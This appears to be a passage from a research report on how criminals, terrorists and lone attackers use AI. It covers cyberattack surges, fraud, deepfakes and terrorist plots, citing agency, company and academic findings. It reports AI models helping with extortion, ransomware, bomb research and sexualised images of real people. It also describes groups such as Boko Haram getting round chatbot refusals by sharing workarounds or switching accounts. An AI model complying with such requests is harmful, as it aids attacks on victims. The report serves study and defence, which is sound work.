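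Those figures cover much more than attacks by nonstate actors. Participants most often expected such an event to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, followed by military systems. They less often expected it to come from people deliberately using AI as a weapon or from transport accidents.

The forecasts of cybercrime are more relevant to nonstate actors and easier to check. The FBI recorded nearly $21 billion in losses in 2025, about twice the 2022 figure. The median expert expected losses of $46 billion in 2031 if AI improves slowly and $70 billion if it improves rapidly. In both cases losses would grow more slowly than they did from 2022 to 2025, since doubling every three years would take them past $80 billion by 2031. The experts may expect defences to improve, or they may be cautious about extending a steep trend. Their median forecasts for 2026 were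 $25 billion with slow AI progress and $31 billion with rapid progress, so the FBI's figure for that year will be an early test.

### The Belfer Center's predictions

In the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (2026), Casper and three colleagues imagine that terrorists have already used AI in a major attack involving hacking, biology or chemistry. They then look for mistakes by developers, distributors and governments that could have made it possible. The paper ends with two hypothetical scenarios and nine falsifiable predictions about how the first such attack might happen.

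In *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (Pazzanese, 2026), Casper defines a "major" attack as one that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage. The group used these numbers because some AI laws set similar thresholds. The financial threshold is a hundredth of the one in the Forecasting Research Institute's question, so the two are not directly comparable.

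In the interview, Casper predicted that the attackers would probably use either an open-weight model or a closed frontier model with poor safeguards. This is plausible because models of both kinds have often failed safeguard tests, but it would be hard to prove wrong. The prediction would fail mainly if the attackers used a well-protected closed model, and after a successful attack many people would conclude that the model's safeguards had been poor. The prediction would be more informative if it gave separate probabilities for open and closed models and defined poor safeguards in advance.

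The predictions also assume that an attack happens, so they can't be used to estimate how likely one is. They could still help a government decide what to check. If an attack happened, investigators could compare the attackers' model, its safeguards and its developer's decisions with what the group had predicted.

### How much weight to give forecasts

Forecasters do best when they can make many similar predictions and learn from the results. There has been no series of major AI-enabled attacks to learn from, so agreement among experts may partly reflect shared assumptions. An article in CTC Sentinel (2026), a counterterrorism journal published at West Point, argues that predictions of AI-enabled terrorism often rest more on worst-case speculation than on demonstrated use. But a lack of past attacks is also poor evidence of safety, because the tools have changed so quickly.

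Forecasters have so far underestimated how quickly AI would answer hard questions and overestimated how much it would help novices act on the answers. Biology experts predicted that AI would match o3's performance on the virology test at least five years later than it did. Before Active Site's trial, other experts and superforecasters predicted that 27% of people with AI and 12% of people without it would complete the central tasks. The actual rates were 5.2% with AI and 6.6% without it.

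An estimate of epidemic risk depends on both judgements, and on how many people want to cause an epidemic and whether anyone stops them. Errors in opposite directions might cancel out, but there is no good reason to expect them to. The 0.3% and 1.5% figures are therefore more useful as a record of how concerned informed forecasters were than as measurements of risk. When a forecast and a trial address the same question, the trial should count for much more, even if it is as small and uncertain as Active Site's.

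## Reports of AI use by hackers and fraudsters

Intelligence agencies, AI developers and security firms have begun to record how criminals actually use AI, which trials and forecasts can only suggest. Their reports from autumn 2026 describe a sharp rise in hacking, mostly through weaknesses that attackers already knew how to exploit. AI has made attacks faster, cheaper and more numerous. There is less evidence that it lets unskilled people do skilled work, though a few cases suggest it does. Nobody has established what share of the abuse involves open-weight models. The best evidence of harm from these models concerns sexual deepfakes rather than hacking.

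### The rise since September 2026

On 24 November 2026 three officials at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Their NCSC post, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, said that attackers had used automated tools that direct an AI model through an attack with little human help. These tools were originally designed for security testers, who attack an organisation's systems at its request to find weaknesses. The officials said that attackers combined them with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", who sell unauthorised access to closed models.

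Some victims suffered outages and others lost control of their systems. According to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, the NCSC found that none of the weaknesses was new and that the agents' tools offered nothing a typical attacker couldn't already get. The officials still described "an uplift in capability", because the automated tools work faster than a person, search more thoroughly and cost little to run. An attacker who once had time to examine a few companies can now examine many, even if each attack uses old methods. The finding about tools also concerns what attackers can obtain, so it doesn't rule out that AI helps people use tools they couldn't operate before.

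The NCSC's account changed quickly. On 22 September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers were issuing fixes at record rates but that nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. On 3 November, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that experts still had not seen one. Three weeks later the agency dated the rise to September. Victims can take weeks to notice and report a breach, which may explain the delay.

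Earlier figures show no surge. According to *NCSC annual review* (Constantin, 2026), the NCSC received 1,831 reports of attacks in the year to 31 August 2026, helped with 337 and rated 80 as nationally significant. The corresponding figures in the agency's previous review were 1,727, 429 and 204. Unless the NCSC changed how it classifies incidents, serious attacks on Britain became less common in the year before the rise began.

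### Counting the attacks

Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). That is nearly eight times the spring's daily rate. Hackers exposed about 260 million personal records in roughly half a year, more than twice Japan's population, so many people must appear more than once. *Double Trouble* attributes many of the attacks to AI tools, and Gooding (2026), in *Cyberattacks Are Skyrocketing in Japan as Researchers Trace AI-Assisted Intrusions*, reports that researchers have traced some of them. But the regulator counts breaches of all kinds, and one breach at a shared supplier can produce reports from many of its customers.

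The FBI warned on 5 December that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, according to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026). The FBI had said in November that both criminals and state-sponsored groups were using one of the free tools, so a rise in attacks with such a tool does not necessarily mean that nonstate actors are carrying out more of them.

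Reuters surveyed 16 security, technology and insurance firms about October. Most reported large increases, according to Claims Journal's *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge* (2026), but the differences between firms are large too:

| Firm | Change in October 2026 | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Sygnia | Three times as many attacks | October 2025 |
| Cisco | More than twice as many incidents | Its 2026 average |
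| Kroll | 72% more incidents | October 2025 |
| LevelBlue | 60% more incidents | October 2025 |
| Rapid7 | 41% more incidents, but no more severe ones | October 2025 |
| Booz Allen Hamilton | 27% more incidents | October 2025 |
| Sophos | No more incidents, but 23% more billable hours | October 2025 |
| Huntress | No more incidents | October 2025 |

Sygnia's chief executive, Guy Segal, said that on 29 October alone the company turned away as many victims as it had from January to June. Such figures probably exaggerate the rise, because a victim that one firm rejects will call others, and each may log the request. Counts of completed investigations understate it when every investigator is busy. These firms also sell protection against the attacks they describe, so they benefit from reporting a rise, which makes the flat figures from Sophos and Huntress more persuasive.

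None of these counts separates attacks that used AI from attacks that didn't. Some of the rise could come from defenders using AI. Martin reports that developers of Linux, the free operating system that runs most of the internet's servers, fixed more than 1,000 flaws in a single month, and attackers can learn from each fix before every user has installed it. *The humans burning out on AI's cyber frontlines* (Sabin, 2026) reports that security staff are dealing with newly found flaws and false alarms as well as attacks, so their exhaustion doesn't measure how many attacks succeed.

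Still, the reports come from several countries and from organisations with different interests, and most agree on the timing, so a real increase is very likely. It is uncertain how much AI contributed to it.

### The European Commission and other public victims

On 22 October, the European Commission detected the first signs of a cyberattack, which it confirmed four weeks later. Its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, called the attack an "AI-generated cyber campaign". Martin (2026), in *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool*, writes that it reportedly disrupted payroll, leave requests, medical reimbursements and translation for more than ten days. Regnier knew of no ransom demand and said investigators had found no evidence of a breach affecting staff broadly. Kovacs (2026), in *European Commission Uncovers Data Breach in Cyberattack Investigation*, reports that the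 Commission later found the attackers had exposed the names and email addresses of EU Academy users. EU Academy is the Commission's training website.

The EU's response team reportedly identified the automated tool, which anyone can download. Public reports do not identify the AI model behind it, the attackers or their motives. The case shows that free attack software can help disrupt a large institution, but it is not evidence about open-weight models or, so far, about nonstate actors.

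Other governments have made similar statements with less detail. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that attackers used AI against the Department for Work and Pensions in November, and Canada's government said that AI attacks had hit its digital infrastructure, according to *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity* (Kobie, 2026). These statements show that officials believe AI was involved, but not what the attackers could have done without it.

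### Speed, cost and skill

In their April 2026 *Open Letter to Businesses on AI Cyber Threats*, British ministers Kendall and Jarvis (2026) wrote that serious attacks had long depended on a small number of highly skilled criminals, and that new AI models were becoming able to do work that had required rare expertise. If they are right, AI should increase both the number of people capable of a serious attack and the number of attacks each of them carries out.

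Evidence for the second effect is much stronger. A closed model's developer can read the conversations of an abuser it catches, so the most detailed accounts come from companies like Anthropic. Its *Threat Intelligence Report* of August 2025 described one criminal who used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including hospitals, emergency services and religious institutions, and threatened to publish it. Some ransom demands exceeded $500,000. Claude helped with the break-ins, sorted the stolen data and suggested how much to demand. With this help, one person did what a group of people could already have done without AI.

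In a similar case described by Lawfare, the security research group OALABS Research reported that a single hacker used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies. The attacks were only partly automated, so the hacker still had to direct them.

Anthropic's 2025 report also described a person who sold ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays, for $400 to $1,200 a copy. Anthropic concluded from the conversations that this person could not have written working ransomware without Claude. The company could see only what the seller asked, and a capable programmer may ask for help out of convenience, but this case is better evidence than most published cases that AI increased a criminal's skill.

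Eric Loui, an analyst at the security firm CrowdStrike, described an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina in which the attacker named the target and left nearly everything else to an AI agent. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) reports that the agent found and exploited a weakness within 90 minutes. The attacker may have had the skill to do this by hand, but someone without that skill would have got the same result from the same instructions if they could set up the tool. The attack is therefore evidence that attackers no longer need that skill against a weakly protected target.

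So far, AI seems to have made less difference to the hardest attacks. Rapid7 told Reuters that minor intrusions were spiking while severe ones stayed level. If AI had given ordinary criminals expert skills, severe incidents should have risen as well. The NCSC says that standard precautions would prevent nearly everything it has seen. Automated attacks also leave many detectable traces, though the agency warns that future tools may leave fewer.

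The need for human work also limits how many successful break-ins criminals can exploit. One company that asked Sygnia for help decided to pay its attackers, but the gang replied that it was too busy and would return when it had capacity. A gang that cannot keep up with its negotiations gains less from faster break-ins, at least until it automates the negotiations too.

Abuse of closed models may be becoming more serious. In June 2026 Anthropic published an analysis of 832 accounts it had banned for malicious hacking. *Can AI Make Anyone a Hacker?*, by Raj, reports that the share of users Anthropic rated as medium or high risk rose from 33% to 56% in a year. Better models could have made the same people more dangerous, or Anthropic may have become better at finding dangerous users. OpenAI, by contrast, concluded in its October 2025 report on misuse that criminals and state groups were mostly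 using its models to speed up familiar work and had not gained new offensive abilities. That conclusion predates all the models that drove the large increases in hacking scores in 2026.

The NCSC expects the rise to continue. In its annual review, it judges it "highly likely" that attackers will use AI-powered software in a ransomware attack on critical British infrastructure by 2028. British intelligence assessors use that phrase for a probability of about 80 to 90%. A single such attack on the country's power, water, health or transport systems would fulfil the prediction, so it is little guide to how common these attacks will be. The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) summarises another of the review's forecasts, that AI will increase attackers' speed, scale and efficiency without changing their goals.

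The NCSC expects defenders to keep a structural advantage, because they own the systems and can change them, but only if they invest. In September David Chismon, one of its technology chiefs, argued that attackers would benefit more in the short term, since few organisations can yet trust an AI agent to defend a live network. The agency's earlier forecasts have held up reasonably well. In 2025 it judged it highly likely that AI hacking tools would spread to a wider range of state and nonstate actors by 2027, and by November 2026 it was reporting attacks using tools anyone could download.

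### Identifying the model behind an attack

Victims usually see the effects of an attack, but not the model that helped plan it. Network records may reveal an automated tool through its speed or pattern of requests. But many such tools work with several models, so identifying the tool doesn't identify the model. CyberScoop reports that hackers increasingly have new software written for each attack, which makes it harder to link an attack even to a known group.

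Developers of closed models can search their records for abuse, but no company has records of what people do with models they download and run on private machines. Published cases are therefore bound to overrepresent closed models.

An invented example shows how large this bias could be. Suppose 1,000 criminals use closed models and another 1,000 use open ones. Police and security researchers identify the model in 2% of each group's cases, or 20 closed and 20 open. The developers of the closed models catch another 300 of their own users. The public record then contains 320 cases with closed models and 20 with open ones, so closed models account for 94% of known abuse but only half of actual abuse.

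Criminals also get access to closed models illegally, which makes the line between open and closed less clear in practice. In December 2024 Microsoft sued a group that had used stolen customer credentials to reach AI services on Microsoft's cloud and had resold the access. Buyers used the services to make sexual images of celebrities, among other things. A developer that traces such abuse to an account may find only the customer whose credentials were stolen. The NCSC mentions open models and illegal resellers together and does not estimate how much each contributes.

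The AI services that criminals sell to one another provide more evidence. *Malla: Demystifying Real-world Large Language Model Integrated Malicious Services* (Lin, Cui and colleagues, 2024) studied 212 of these services and identified eight models behind them. Some services passed requests on to closed models from companies such as OpenAI, while others ran open models with weak or missing safeguards. In 2025 the security firm Cato Networks examined two newer criminal chatbots and found that one relied on xAI's closed Grok and the other on Mistral's open-weight Mixtral. Criminals have therefore used both closed and open models for years, but a count of products for sale doesn't show how often people use those products, and it misses anyone who downloads a model directly.

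A criminal's own computer is the best source of evidence about which AI models they used. OALABS could name the two models behind the 14 break-ins because someone gave it a copy of the hacker's working files. Investigators rarely get such a copy, and police seldom publish what they find on seized machines. A government could reduce the uncertainty by asking police who recover this kind of evidence to record which model was used, or that they found no sign of AI.

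CrowdStrike's observations are some of the strongest public evidence that open models matter for hacking. The company is tracking dozens of groups that increasingly leave decisions to AI agents, and Loui says that many get good enough results from older models, such as DeepSeek's, whose safeguards are easy to overcome. This fits Cronin's finding that violent groups usually adapt common technology instead of the newest. It also makes the capability lag that AISI measured less reassuring, because criminals may not need even the best open model to attack targets that have neglected basic precautions.

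Making a new release safer also has limited effect because attackers can keep using older models. According to Raj, Moonshot removed hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training before publishing the model's weights. The model's score on the company's own test of finding and exploiting flaws fell from 90.5% to 81%. Even a much larger reduction would not have affected the models that attackers had already downloaded.

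However, Lawfare judged that attackers could not simply ask an open-weight model to run a whole campaign, and that these models mainly speed up the work of experts. It made that judgement before K3.1 Pro completed several simulated attacks by itself. The judgement may still be right about well-defended networks, since those simulations had no human defenders.

### Fraud

Fraudsters need convincing messages, voices and faces more than technical skill, and AI produces them cheaply. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million after a video call with deepfakes, or realistic AI imitations, of the company's finance chief and other colleagues. Police did not name the AI model used. Criminals had imitated a chief executive's voice by 2019, but almost none of them could have faked a video meeting with several colleagues at that time.

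The FBI's *Internet Crime Report* for 2025 was its first to count complaints that mentioned AI. The FBI received more than 22,000 of these complaints, with losses of about $893 million, roughly 4% of all losses it recorded that year. Many victims cannot tell when a message or voice is AI-generated, so the true share is probably higher. But some of the victims who reported AI would have lost money to an ordinary fraud anyway, so AI did not cause all of the $893 million in reported losses.

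An experiment gives a better idea of what AI adds to a fraudulent email. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, sent personalised messages to 101 volunteers and recorded how many clicked a link. The results were:

| Who wrote the message | Share who clicked |
|---|---|
| Nobody in particular (a generic message) | 12% |
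| Human experts | 54% |
| AI alone | 54% |
| AI with a human editor | 56% |

The AI messages came from closed models and did no better than the experts' messages. An expert fraudster would therefore save only time and money, but the time matters because researching each victim used to be too slow for mass fraud. A novice who would otherwise have sent generic messages would gain much more, so this is a clear case of AI replacing a skill. Each group had only about 25 people, so the true click rates could be quite different from those measured, and clicking a link is only one step towards losing money.

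Open weights are probably not essential for this kind of fraud. A fraudulent email can look exactly like an honest one, so a closed model has little basis for refusing to write it. Consumer Reports tested six commercial voice-copying services in 2025 and found that four had no meaningful way to check that the speaker had consented to the copying. To copy a voice, a fraudster could use one of these services or any of the thousands of speech models on Hugging Face, and a recording of the call seldom shows which was used. A downloaded model does protect a high-volume fraudster from having an account shut down.

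### Sexual deepfakes

Sexual deepfakes provide the strongest evidence that downloadable models have added to harm, because researchers can count the models that people adapted to imitate particular victims. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) reports almost 35,000 such models on the model-sharing sites Hugging Face and Civitai, most of them on Civitai. Users had downloaded them nearly 15 million times since November 2022. Women were the targets of 96% of the models. Targets ranged from global celebrities to Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers, and many of the models' descriptions signalled that they were for sexual images.

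Those descriptions are public, so this evidence avoids much of the problem of identifying the model afterwards. People made these variants by fine-tuning open-weight image models. The variants make creating images faster and also open it to people who can't edit photographs. However, someone may download a variant without making an image, or make one and never share it, so the study cannot establish how many of the women came to harm.

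UNICEF estimated in 2026, from surveys in 11 countries, that at least 1.2 million children had learned within the past year that someone had turned their images into sexual deepfakes. The figure excludes children who never found out. A child is also unlikely to know whether the person responsible used a downloaded model, an app built on one or a closed service.

The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes images of child sexual abuse online, found 3,440 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, compared with 13 in 2024. In 2023, it had warned that offenders were running freely available image models on their own computers, where nobody could detect what they produced. The increase is partly due to better video models, and the figures include only videos the charity found online.

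Closed models can cause similar harm when their developers neglect safeguards. Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X asked Grok, the closed model built into it, to undress people in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. Users needed no special hardware or technical skill, and they could publish the results on the same site. After a public outcry, Grok's developer, xAI, restricted what the model would do with pictures of real people.

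## Recorded cases of terrorist groups and lone attackers using AI

Terrorists and lone attackers tend to leave better evidence of their AI use than hackers do, because many are killed or arrested and police seize their phones and computers. In cases from 2025 and 2026, people asked AI for help with weapons, preparation and tactics. Where the tool is known, it was nearly always a hosted chatbot, usually ChatGPT, and none of the cases below is known to involve a downloaded model. Most of the attackers could probably have found the same help elsewhere. The clearest sign that AI made a group more dangerous comes from Nigeria, where former members of Boko Haram say AI improved their weapons and tactics.

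### What the incident counts include

Tech Against Terrorism tracks publicly known incidents of terrorist, extremist or mass violence in which AI served as an "operational assistant", according to Deutscher Präventionstag's *Extremist exploitation of AI is no longer hypothetical* (2026). By July 2026 the tracker had recorded more than 30 cases, which involved at least 11 AI tools and were linked to more than 70 deaths.

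This rule leaves out propaganda and any case the authorities have kept secret. It includes mass violence without a political motive, such as some school shootings, so the total isn't a count of terrorist attacks.

The tracker links a death to AI if the attacker used AI in a way that fits the rule, whether or not AI caused the death. To estimate how many deaths AI caused, researchers would need to know what each attacker would have done with only a search engine and other ordinary sources. Some would have killed just as many people. Bad advice from a chatbot may have made some attacks less deadly.

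The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a research institute in The Hague, made a narrower count that covers only Europe and North America. Its October 2026 paper, *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI*, reported at least eleven terrorist and extremist plots since the start of 2025 that involved generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or sound. Some of these plots are probably in the tracker too, so the two totals can't be added.

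*AI Use in Terrorist Plots and Attacks Surges in 2025* (Broekaert and Webber, 2025) reports a notable rise in terrorists' use of AI that year. Attackers in its database used AI to learn about subjects such as explosives and avoiding detection, to visualize a planned attack, and to refine their plans in conversation with it.

More cases don't necessarily mean that AI is making more attacks possible. Wells (2025) predicted in *Mapping Terrorist AI Use* that AI would appear more often in investigations simply because hundreds of millions of people were using it, many of them in place of a search engine. If 40% of young men used a chatbot for everyday questions and young male attackers were no different, about 40% of those attackers would have used one even if chatbots had never helped anyone commit a crime. None of the three counts compares attackers with similar nonviolent people.

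The counts could also understate current use. Adam Hadley, who runs Tech Against Terrorism, points out that prosecutions reflect what people did months or years earlier, and that many cases never lead to a charge.

### Four plots

A car exploded near the Red Fort in Delhi in November 2025, killing more than a dozen people. If the tracker includes all of these deaths, they make up about a fifth of its total. *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (McElroy, 2026) reports that Tech Against Terrorism found that a cell aligned with al-Qaeda had used ChatGPT to research bomb-making before the explosion. CSIS cites a charge sheet filed in May 2026, in which India's National Investigation Agency reportedly alleges that the principal accused used YouTube and ChatGPT to learn how to make a rocket.

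The charge sheet is the prosecution's account and is weak evidence that ChatGPT contributed to the deaths. The accused also had access to YouTube. The bomb was in a car, so any advice about rockets may have been irrelevant, although CSIS takes "rocket" to mean an improvised explosive device. There is no public information on whether ChatGPT answered, whether the answer was correct or whether anyone followed it.

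In January 2025 Matthew Livelsberger, a serving US special forces soldier, died in a Tesla Cybertruck that exploded outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas. AI Incident Database's *ChatGPT Reportedly Referenced During Las Vegas Cybertruck Explosion Planning* describes searches for publicly available information on explosives, ammunition and the rules for buying and using fireworks. ChatGPT may have saved Livelsberger some time, but his training meant he needed it less than almost any other attacker would.

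The New York case of June 2025 is harder to judge. Police arrested a man for throwing a homemade explosive device onto subway tracks, and he then said he had "used AI" to help make it. He may have had no other way to learn, but suspects also have reasons to shift responsibility, and Wells mentions no chat records to confirm his account.

In May 2025, a 16-year-old in Pirkkala, Finland, stabbed fellow pupils at school after using AI to draft a manifesto and prepare for the attack. A stabbing requires no technical knowledge, so AI could have mattered mainly by helping him write the manifesto or by making the plan seem more reasonable to him. His conversations with the AI might show whether it made the plan seem more reasonable.

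Wells concluded in September 2025, before the Delhi bombing, that none of the public cases showed AI providing a capability that would have been hard to get by other means. He also doubted whether at least two of the Las Vegas, Pirkkala and New York cases were terrorism. The Delhi bombing clearly was, but the public evidence about it doesn't overturn his conclusion about capability.

### Hosted chatbots or downloaded models

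The table sorts these and several other cases by the tool that the attackers reportedly used.

| Case | Tool | How the user reached it |
|---|---|---|
| Windsor Castle, December 2021 | "Sarai", a companion chatbot | Hosted service |
| Boko Haram, about 2023–2025 | ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek | Hosted services, with accounts and subscriptions |
| Las Vegas, January 2025 | ChatGPT | Hosted service |
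| Tira, Israel, March 2025 | ChatGPT | Hosted service |
| Florida State University, April 2025 | ChatGPT | Hosted service |
| Pirkkala, May 2025 | Not named | Unknown |
| New York, June 2025 | Not named | Unknown |
| Delhi, November 2025 | ChatGPT | Hosted service |
| Montreal, August 2026 | Not named | Unknown |

In the Israeli case, prosecutors charged another 16-year-old with an attempted attack after he had consulted ChatGPT, according to the AI Incident Database. In Florida, lawyers for the victims of a university shooting say the accused was in constant contact with ChatGPT and may have received advice from it, according to OECD's *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Aided Florida State University Shooter* (2026). ICCT reports that Montreal police arrested a teenager on suspicion of planning a school attack and alleged that the teenager had used AI to plan it.

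These cases suggest that terrorist groups and lone attackers haven't mainly relied on open weights to get AI so far. Boko Haram's list includes DeepSeek, which publishes its weights, and Meta AI, which ran on Meta's open-weight Llama models at the time, but members appear to have used the companies' own services. The group could have used those services in the same way if neither company had published its weights.

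Some use of downloaded models has probably gone unnoticed. An article from the Global Network on Extremism and Technology (GNET) warns that attackers who run an open model locally can do their early research where it is hard to observe. This gap in the record should still be smaller than it is for hacking, because police who seize an attacker's computer can find the model's files, which take up several gigabytes. The gap is larger when nobody catches the attacker or the police don't know what to look for.

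Developers of hosted services have a chance to intervene, though they don't always take it. Digital Public Square's *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?* describes a shooter who allegedly used ChatGPT to plan an attack. OpenAI's safety team had recommended telling the police, but the company did not. If the shooter had used a downloaded model, no company would have seen the conversation.

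### Boko Haram's AI units

Boko Haram, an insurgent movement based in northeast Nigeria, has two main rival factions, Islamic State West Africa Province and a group known by the initials JAS. In July 2026 the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy published a study by Antonia Juelich, who had conducted 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former Boko Haram members. Most interviews took place in 2023 and 2024, according to Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026), and the last were in mid-2025.

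HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* summarises what they told her. Both factions had AI units behind the front line that put commanders' questions to chatbots, turned the answers into advice and managed the group's accounts. Ordinary fighters generally couldn't use the tools. Foreign operatives, some with links to Islamic State, trained selected commanders between 2023 and 2025 and supplied laptops, accounts and follow-up support. Between 30 and 50 leaders and fighters reportedly attended one session.

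The units asked chatbots for help identifying captured military equipment, repairing weapons, making explosives more powerful, planning attacks and working out afterwards what had gone wrong. When the chatbots refused, as they sometimes did, trained members found ways around the refusals, asked the foreign trainers for help or switched accounts. The safety tests in earlier sections mostly involved one person and one conversation, so they may overestimate how well refusals work against an organisation whose members share ways around them.

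Former members credited AI with larger explosions and better use of fighters. One described an attack in which the group sent 200 fighters and lost 60, and said they had learned from AI that sending only 20 sometimes made sense. Commanders might have drawn that lesson from the losses alone. The claim about explosives is more specific, but nobody has published chat records or test results that would confirm it. HSToday notes that the study doesn't measure how much AI improved the group's capabilities or claim that AI enabled attacks that would otherwise have been impossible.

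The study still considerably changes what is known about how jihadist groups use AI. France 24's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026) reports that researchers had mostly inferred this from what the groups' supporters posted online, and so they mostly found propaganda. Juelich gained access to these interviewees after almost a decade of work on the group. Her sample is small and includes only people who left and were willing to talk, some of whom may have exaggerated. But members of rival factions gave similar accounts, and Graig Klein, a terrorism researcher at Leiden University, told France 24 that the interviews supported his own findings.

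The two factions also organised their use of AI by creating specialist units, training commanders and setting rules for access. This makes the capability harder to destroy, since it doesn't depend on one skilled member. Horowitz's theory predicts that a group's ability to reorganise will limit what it gains from a cheap technology. Many smaller groups couldn't reorganise in this way, although Islamic State's trainers can save a local group much of the work.

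### Propaganda, recruitment and money

Islamic State's branch in Afghanistan, Islamic State Khorasan Province (ISKP), has been the most visible user of AI propaganda. It released news bulletins with an artificial presenter after attacks on a Moscow concert hall in March 2024 and in Bamiyan, Afghanistan, that May. Using an artificial presenter leaves police with no real presenter to identify. ISKP reportedly began running AI courses for its propaganda staff in 2023, according to CSIS. At least one group affiliated with al-Qaeda has offered workshops on visual propaganda and a guide to using chatbots to radicalise recruits.

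Few groups seem to have made these experiments routine. Wells found that ISKP's presenter didn't become a regular feature and that most of Islamic State's AI material came from supporters, who used AI to make images and videos and to translate the group's weekly newspaper. He found only isolated examples from al-Qaeda. Far-right extremists used AI more widely, for instance to make anti-immigrant images in Italy, Germany, France and Ireland. But AI content appeared in about 2% of posts on X by a range of British far-right groups and personalities between January and May 2025.

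Translation may be the most useful of these applications, because a small group can now address people in languages that none of its members speak. Nobody has shown that the extra material wins more recruits. Wells found little evidence that extremist content has surged or that AI propaganda appeals more strongly to its audience. Jihadist groups run a particular risk in using AI propaganda, since followers who look to religious authorities may think less of a message that a machine wrote.

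A chatbot could also affect recruitment by talking to one person for weeks. On Christmas Day 2021, police arrested Jaswant Singh Chail at Windsor Castle with a crossbow. He had discussed his plan to kill Queen Elizabeth II with Sarai, a chatbot that he regarded as his girlfriend. He didn't need technical advice to carry a crossbow, so if Sarai contributed, it was through encouragement. *Radicalisation in Closed Loops* (2026), a report from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, recommends that developers test how their models behave in longer and escalating conversations. It also recommends responses other than refusing or closing the account, neither of which changes the person's mind.

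CSIS thinks a chatbot alone is unlikely to turn people into terrorists, since most isolated people never become violent and recruitment has often depended on friends, relatives and charismatic leaders. That argument is reasonable for the population as a whole, but less reassuring about the few people who are already considering violence and have nobody else to talk to.

There is even less evidence on whether terrorist groups have used AI to raise or move money. CSIS expects AI to help them with fake charities, forged documents and online scams, all of which criminals already use. In June 2026, JCAT (2026), a US counterterrorism team that advises police and other responders, published guidance on AI-assisted fraud in support of terrorism. A briefing on the subject republished by The Republic of Agora (2026) relied mainly on published material and limited tests of whether leading models refused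 undisguised requests for help with terrorist fundraising and money laundering. Even when a model agrees to write a false appeal for donations, such a test can't show whether any group has raised money with one.

Wells observes that organised criminals have adopted AI faster than terrorists, and that its effects on crime are easier to see. Fraud probably explains much of the difference, because a fraudster can make money from every extra convincing message, while an extremist group may gain very little from one more video.

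### Efficiency or transformation

Andrew Glazzard, David McIlhatton and Paul Martin, security researchers at Coventry University, argued in May 2026 that AI makes terrorists more efficient without fundamentally changing what they can do. They used affordance theory, which asks what uses, or affordances, a tool's features offer a particular user. Most people see a car as transport, for example, while an attacker may see it as a weapon. An affordance can be hidden until somebody notices it, or false, as when a chatbot confidently gives instructions that don't work.

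They took two existing lists of the traits that make a technology attractive to terrorists, one of them Cronin's, and grouped the 19 traits under capability, availability and effect. They acknowledge that nobody has tested either list against evidence.

They accept that AI speeds up propaganda and research on targets. They found far less evidence of new kinds of attack, because terrorists usually adapt familiar objects and rarely work at the limits of scientific knowledge. Al-Qaeda invested heavily in chemical and biological weapons but never demonstrated a serious operational capability. They rate AI as widely available, though only 13% of people in Chad, which faces a severe terrorist threat, used the internet in 2025. They expect AI propaganda to have a small effect, since people resist persuasion and terrorists' AI content has to compete with everybody else's.

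They also point to politicians' failed warnings, in 2003 of terrorist attacks with weapons of mass destruction and in 2009 of attacks with computers. Researchers have yet to confidently attribute a single destructive cyberattack to a terrorist organisation, and attackers have meanwhile used knives and vehicles. Preparing for an imagined threat takes money and attention away from the real one. Broekaert and Clarke, who have studied how Islamic State adopts technology, similarly criticise the assumption that new destructive tactics must transform terrorism or lead to mass violence.

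This history is a good reason to distrust confident predictions, but it's weaker evidence about cyberattacks than it was a year ago. A lack of skills is one likely reason terrorists didn't carry out cyberattacks, but Kimi K3.1 Pro can now complete attacks on some simulated networks by itself.

In July 2026 Hadley replied that he agreed with nearly all of this reasoning, but concluded that terrorists' preference for ordinary technology should make open-weight models more worrying. He argued that if terrorists favour tools that are accessible, cheap, simple, adaptable and hard to detect, then a powerful model without safeguards, running on a private computer, is close to ideal. It requires no account, keeps no records on a company's servers, and cannot be withdrawn.

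Hadley also argues that a model can help an attacker without revealing one decisive secret. Over a long conversation, it can correct a mistake, suggest a better target and remove a doubt, and these small contributions add up. Hadley worries most about people who radicalise themselves, and agrees that existing organisations adopt AI slowly. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* reports that Tech Against Terrorism has since extended its benchmark to more than 130 models, and that three in five failed.

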